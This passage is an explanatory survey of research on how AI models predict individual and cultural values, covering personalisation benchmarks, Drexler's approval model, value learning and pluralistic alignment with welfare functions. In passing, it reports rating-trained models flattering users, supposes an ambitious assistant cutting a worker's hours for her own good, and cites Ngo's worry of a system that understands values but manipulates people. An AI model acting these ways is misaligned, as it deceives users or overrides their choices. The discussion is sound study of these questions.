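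The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Park and colleagues tested their model mainly on standard questions about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and other survey answers often touched on. Peng and colleagues chose subjects far from the information given to the twins, which was a harder test of transfer. The models also differed. Park and colleagues did reproduce one of the earlier failures. Their demographic simulations agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time, and with the actual person only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, agreement with the simulation of nobody in particular fell to 64%, and agreement with the actual person rose to 73%.

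There is also modest but direct evidence that a system can learn a new user's values from very little information. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers. On one dataset, it predicted 62.5% of the person's other answers, compared with 49.7% for a version that knew only how people in general had answered. When the researchers replaced each person's profile with somebody else's, accuracy fell to 51.1%, so most of the improvement came from having the right person's profile.

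### Giving each person what they want

Predicting answers to a survey is easier to test than giving someone a reply they will like. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could pick up preferences that users had revealed only in passing, such as a favourite food mentioned in an email they wanted corrected. The leading models tested, including GPT-5, chose or wrote a suitable reply only 37% to 48% of the time. Guessing would have scored 25% on the multiple-choice version. A much smaller model reached 53% after training on the task, and 55% when it also learned to keep short notes about each user. The users were simulated, and GPT-5 had helped to create them, but the result suggests that the larger models were limited more by a lack of training on the task than by their size.

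*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose between two good answers when only one suited a particular user. The best model reached 75.94% accuracy, but in the main test the models did not see the user's profile. Their success must therefore have come mostly from the overlap between what each user wanted and what most people want, so the score is poor evidence of their ability to model individuals.

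Tests with real people are rarer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model, the second had a written description of the user, the third was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth had also learned from that user's own ratings.

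| | Chosen as the best first reply | Average rating compared with the ordinary model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points to what the model gained from the pooled ratings. People may want much the same things from a chatbot's reply, or this method may have been bad at finding the differences. Giving the model a description of the user made the results worse, mostly because that version wrote shorter replies. The models were all fairly small, so a stronger one might have made better use of the information it was given.

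Kirk and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, play the part of each participant. Taken together, the simulated users ranked the four versions almost exactly as the real people had. But GPT-4o picked the individual's favourite only 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32% when it held its own conversations. Guessing would give 25%, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A system can therefore predict a population's preferences very well but those of its individual members poorly.

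Two other studies suggest that individual differences are too large to ignore. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another. The gap suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the method, but even 0.43 leaves a lot of room for differences in taste. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), replies adapted to the user won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users but only 38.1% for those who responded least. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose adapted replies did better for every type of user, although it ranked sixth for general reply quality. Adapting to people therefore seems to be partly separate from being good at conversation.

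### Whose values models reflect

Models' predictions and actions also differ in research on whole countries. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They told the model that its user came from a certain country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to the country's real answers.

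For GPT-5.4, mentioning the user's country reduced the gap by 0.007, role-playing by 0.031, and prediction by 0.073, from about 0.34 to 0.27. The gap could not have reached zero, because the model gave a single answer and people in the same country disagree. Prediction also worked best for two of the other three models, while the three methods were almost equal for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models improved most on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and did poorly on trust in institutions and democracy.

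It isn't obvious that an assistant should change its answer because of a user's nationality. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this, and a model that knew what most Egyptians think could reasonably avoid assuming that an Egyptian user agrees. But advice that isn't adapted to the user still reflects some set of values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined 840 replies by three leading models to personal dilemmas from people in ten countries. Compared with local survey answers, the advice put too much weight on the individual and too little on the group, most strongly in Nigeria. In Japan it put too much weight on the group, because the models followed an old stereotype of Japanese culture. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models also leaned towards American values, and that questioning them in Chinese or giving them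 a Chinese identity reduced this only slightly.

Models trained to predict differences between groups can do so quite well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one, small enough to run on a laptop, that got the direction of these differences right 84.3% of the time on familiar kinds of survey. Claude Opus 5 was right 82.9% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 80.9% and an ordinary statistical model 76.8%. The general models transferred better to unfamiliar kinds of survey. On new questions, the small model misplaced about 4.7% of a group's answers, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

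Even when a system's decisions match what people want, it may not be applying their values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models made decisions on behalf of different organisations. In one field, it found that models were about equally accurate even though some followed an organisation's policy much more closely than others. Similarly, an assistant might give Ana every Wednesday afternoon off only because the clinic is quiet then. Nobody would notice that it had failed to model what she wanted until Wednesdays became busy.

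### Models of human approval

In his model of AI services, Drexler proposed making AI safer by training a system to predict whether people would approve of an action or event. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Drexler suggested training the system on news, fiction, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy, and asking the public to invent difficult cases that would fool it.

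Such a model would take in a described outcome and return a judgement, such as that most people would object to a hospital saving money by turning off its heating. It would not have to predict what an action will cause. Other AI services could use it to reject bad plans early and to fill in what a client had not specified. Christiano used the term *approval-directed* for an agent that chooses the action its overseer would rate most highly. The model could also help such an agent apply the overseer's past judgements to a new kind of situation.

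Drexler expected the model to make mistakes and wanted the system to consult people when it was unsure. He thought it would be easier to predict whether people care about something than whether they would approve of it. An assistant might not know whether Ana would accept a Wednesday shift for double pay, but it could know that the question matters to her, so it would ask. It wouldn't need to ask about details she probably doesn't care about, such as which pen she uses to sign the schedule.

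He acknowledged that a model for wide use would have to account for people's differing preferences, including their disapproval of what others want. He thought approval might be fairly simple to model for self-driving cars but intractable for decisions that broadly affect society. Kirk and colleagues' results give some support for starting with a general model, since pooled ratings gave most of the benefit. But they also found that training on ratings led their models to flatter users more and make more attempts to befriend them. People rewarded this in a short conversation, though it might be bad for them over months. A model that predicts approval accurately will reproduce such mistakes unless its builders ask what people would approve of after more thought.

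Christiano drew a related distinction in a 2015 essay. In *narrow* value learning, a system learns a person's immediate aims, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In *ambitious* value learning, it learns what the person wants in the very long run, well enough to carry on without them. A narrow learner would give Ana her Wednesday afternoons, while an ambitious one might conclude that she would be happier in another career and cut her hours so that she had time to retrain.

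The argument from human jobs supports only the narrow kind of value learning. Good managers and teachers know a lot about what people are trying to do this month, but hardly any could say what each of those people would ultimately want for the world. If generality required ambitious value learning, humans would not be general. Most of the evidence about personalisation also concerns narrow preferences, though surveys of religious and moral attitudes go somewhat deeper.

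### Understanding and caring

Some people make the stronger claim that a truly general system would need good values, or at least the ability to question the values it has. Geudens (2026), in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, argues that a system that can revise its plans but not its goals has limited generality. He would require a general system to have both *normative generality*, the ability to recognise that a given goal is incoherent, destructive or not worth pursuing, and *epistemic generality*, the ability to find and correct false assumptions in its picture of the world.

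He has a point about the first ability if we treat it as a task. Philosophers, judges and members of ethics committees examine goals as part of their work, and a system that couldn't do this would be unable to do that part of their jobs. But a system can criticise a goal without giving it up. The imagined paperclip maker could write an excellent essay on why paperclips don't matter, if doing so would get it more steel, and then go back to making them.

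A system required to act on its criticism of its goals would have to judge them by some standard. If that standard was bad, the system could abandon a good goal for a worse one, so normative generality doesn't guarantee sound values. Geudens wants systems to be able to tell their creators that their goals are foolish, but a system that can do this could also be mistaken.

Ngo distinguished understanding people's values from caring about them. *AGI safety from first principles* has separate premises that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves and that its goals will conflict with theirs. If understanding people's values were enough to make a system share them, a sufficiently intelligent system could not have conflicting goals. Ngo's main worry was that AGI would understand what people want but not care, because training had given it other motivations. Successful swindlers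 show that this is possible in humans, since they need to know exactly what their victims hope for.

This reply refutes the claim that modelling values produces good values, but not the weaker claim that it helps, since a system trying to benefit people would often fail if it could not predict what they want. Such predictions are also useful to a manipulative system, so a model's skill at making them is better evidence of its abilities than of its safety.

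### When people want different things

An assistant that perfectly predicts what each of its users wants may still be unable to satisfy them all. Researchers who want AI to respect different values therefore have to say what that involves. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of *pluralism* for AI models.

- An **Overton-pluralistic** model gives all the reasonable answers. It might explain that parents are tied to school holidays and that colleagues without children also have families to visit. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
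- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is asked to take, such as that of a parent or of a trade union.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of the staff say yes, it says yes 70% of the time.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, because the model takes on one user's perspective. Distributional pluralism suits someone simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to give advice, since the same person could get opposite answers to the same question on different days. Overton pluralism suits advice on contested subjects, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable.

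Training a language model to behave as people prefer can make it less representative of their opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after such training, and nearly all the trained versions were further from the spread of opinion in real populations. The distance between one of Google's Gemma models and American survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. These models are old now, but newer ones may have the same problem, because training on averaged preferences rewards a popular answer over a representative one. Developers can also train for pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) did so with a single small model, whereas earlier work combined several models.

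None of the three kinds tells the clinic's assistant which schedule to choose. For that, Sorensen and colleagues describe a *welfare function*, which combines everyone's scores into one number. If jᵢ is person i's score for an option and there are n people, one family of these functions is

w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

This is the same family of averages that Fourati used to combine test scores, with p = 1 − α. A larger α gives more weight to whoever does worst. Suppose the assistant knows exactly how the three people would score two schedules.

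| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest score (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule X** | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4.6 | 1 |
| **Schedule Y** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

X is better by the mean, and Y is better by the other two rules. The predictions are already perfect, so improving them could not determine whether X or Y is better. The scores may not be comparable either. If Chloe uses smaller numbers than her colleagues for equally strong wants, and we double hers to correct for this, the mean becomes 7.3 for X and 8 for Y, so Y is now better by the mean too. Some philosophers deny that we can trade different values off against each other at all, in which case no such formula would be right.

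The assistant could predict which rule the three people would prefer, but that would settle the choice only if they agreed. Ben, who gets 10 under X, may favour the mean, while Chloe, who gets 1, favours protecting whoever does worst. Somebody would still have to choose between the two rules.
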